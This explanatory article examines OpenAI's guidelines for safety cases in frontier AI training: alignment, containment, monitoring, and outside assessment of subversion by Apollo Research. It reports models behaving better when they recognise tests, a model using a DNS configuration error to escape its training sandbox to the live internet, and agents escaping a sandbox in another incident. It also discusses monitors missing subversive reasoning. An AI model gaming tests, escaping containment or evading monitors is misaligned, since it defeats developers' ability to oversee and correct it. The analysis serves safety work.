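On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, a team should submit a safety case before it starts a frontier training run. Several senior managers then review it, and any one can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

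The technical measures fall under alignment, containment and monitoring. None of them requires the model to repeat an output.

Alignment measures, such as reviewing the training data and penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests, are meant to make harmful actions less likely. A claim that they work is about which options the model tends to choose, so it belongs at the decision level and needs statistical evidence. That evidence is weak if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, because the trials then don't represent real use. OpenAI recommends tracking how often this happens and setting thresholds that block a run.

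Containment also belongs at the decision level, but the claim is about what the model can reach, whatever it outputs. OpenAI tests containment by having models attack the sandboxes, the closed environments where training takes place. In September, the claim turned out to be false for one training run. A model used a configuration error in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

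Monitoring and record-keeping apply at the action level. The guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can edit them, and pausing a run automatically if staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert in time. The transcripts help staff investigate. The pause can stop further harm, but it can't undo what the agent did before the alert. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30. An agent could therefore continue for an hour under these rules.

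OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. According to Business Today, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is good evidence that the monitors can detect that attack, but weaker evidence that they would detect a future one, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had happened. The replay also cannot show whether staff would have responded correctly to the alert.

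OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now uses safety cases and relies on different protections at different stages. During training, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment, it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. Once a model has broader access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important. The safety argument therefore depends more on the model's tendencies after release, when its users and tasks are also most varied.

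In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Distinguishing the levels supports this view, because a blocked attempt is consistent with the claim that containment works but is evidence against the claim that the model is aligned.

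The published guidelines describe what a safety case should contain, but they don't make the case for a particular run. Even a complete safety case would have weak points. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates the arguments a developer could use for advanced AI on practicality, strength and ability to cope with very powerful systems. Monitoring is among the best on the three criteria combined, but no argument gets full marks on all of them.

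Outsiders have begun to examine some of OpenAI's claims. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, the company signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
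- Demanding tests and simulated attacks do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about training concerns the cause of the model's behaviour and is outside the three levels. The claim about tests is at the decision level and covers only the situations the testers create. To confirm that no model has attempted subversion inside the company, Apollo needs complete records of what models proposed and what they did.

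A record with no alarms can't confirm the claim about detection, because either the models behaved well or the monitors missed something. Apollo could tell these apart by planting known examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors find. If the monitors found all of 300 planted examples, the miss rate would be below 1% at 95% confidence, but only for reasoning that resembles the examples.
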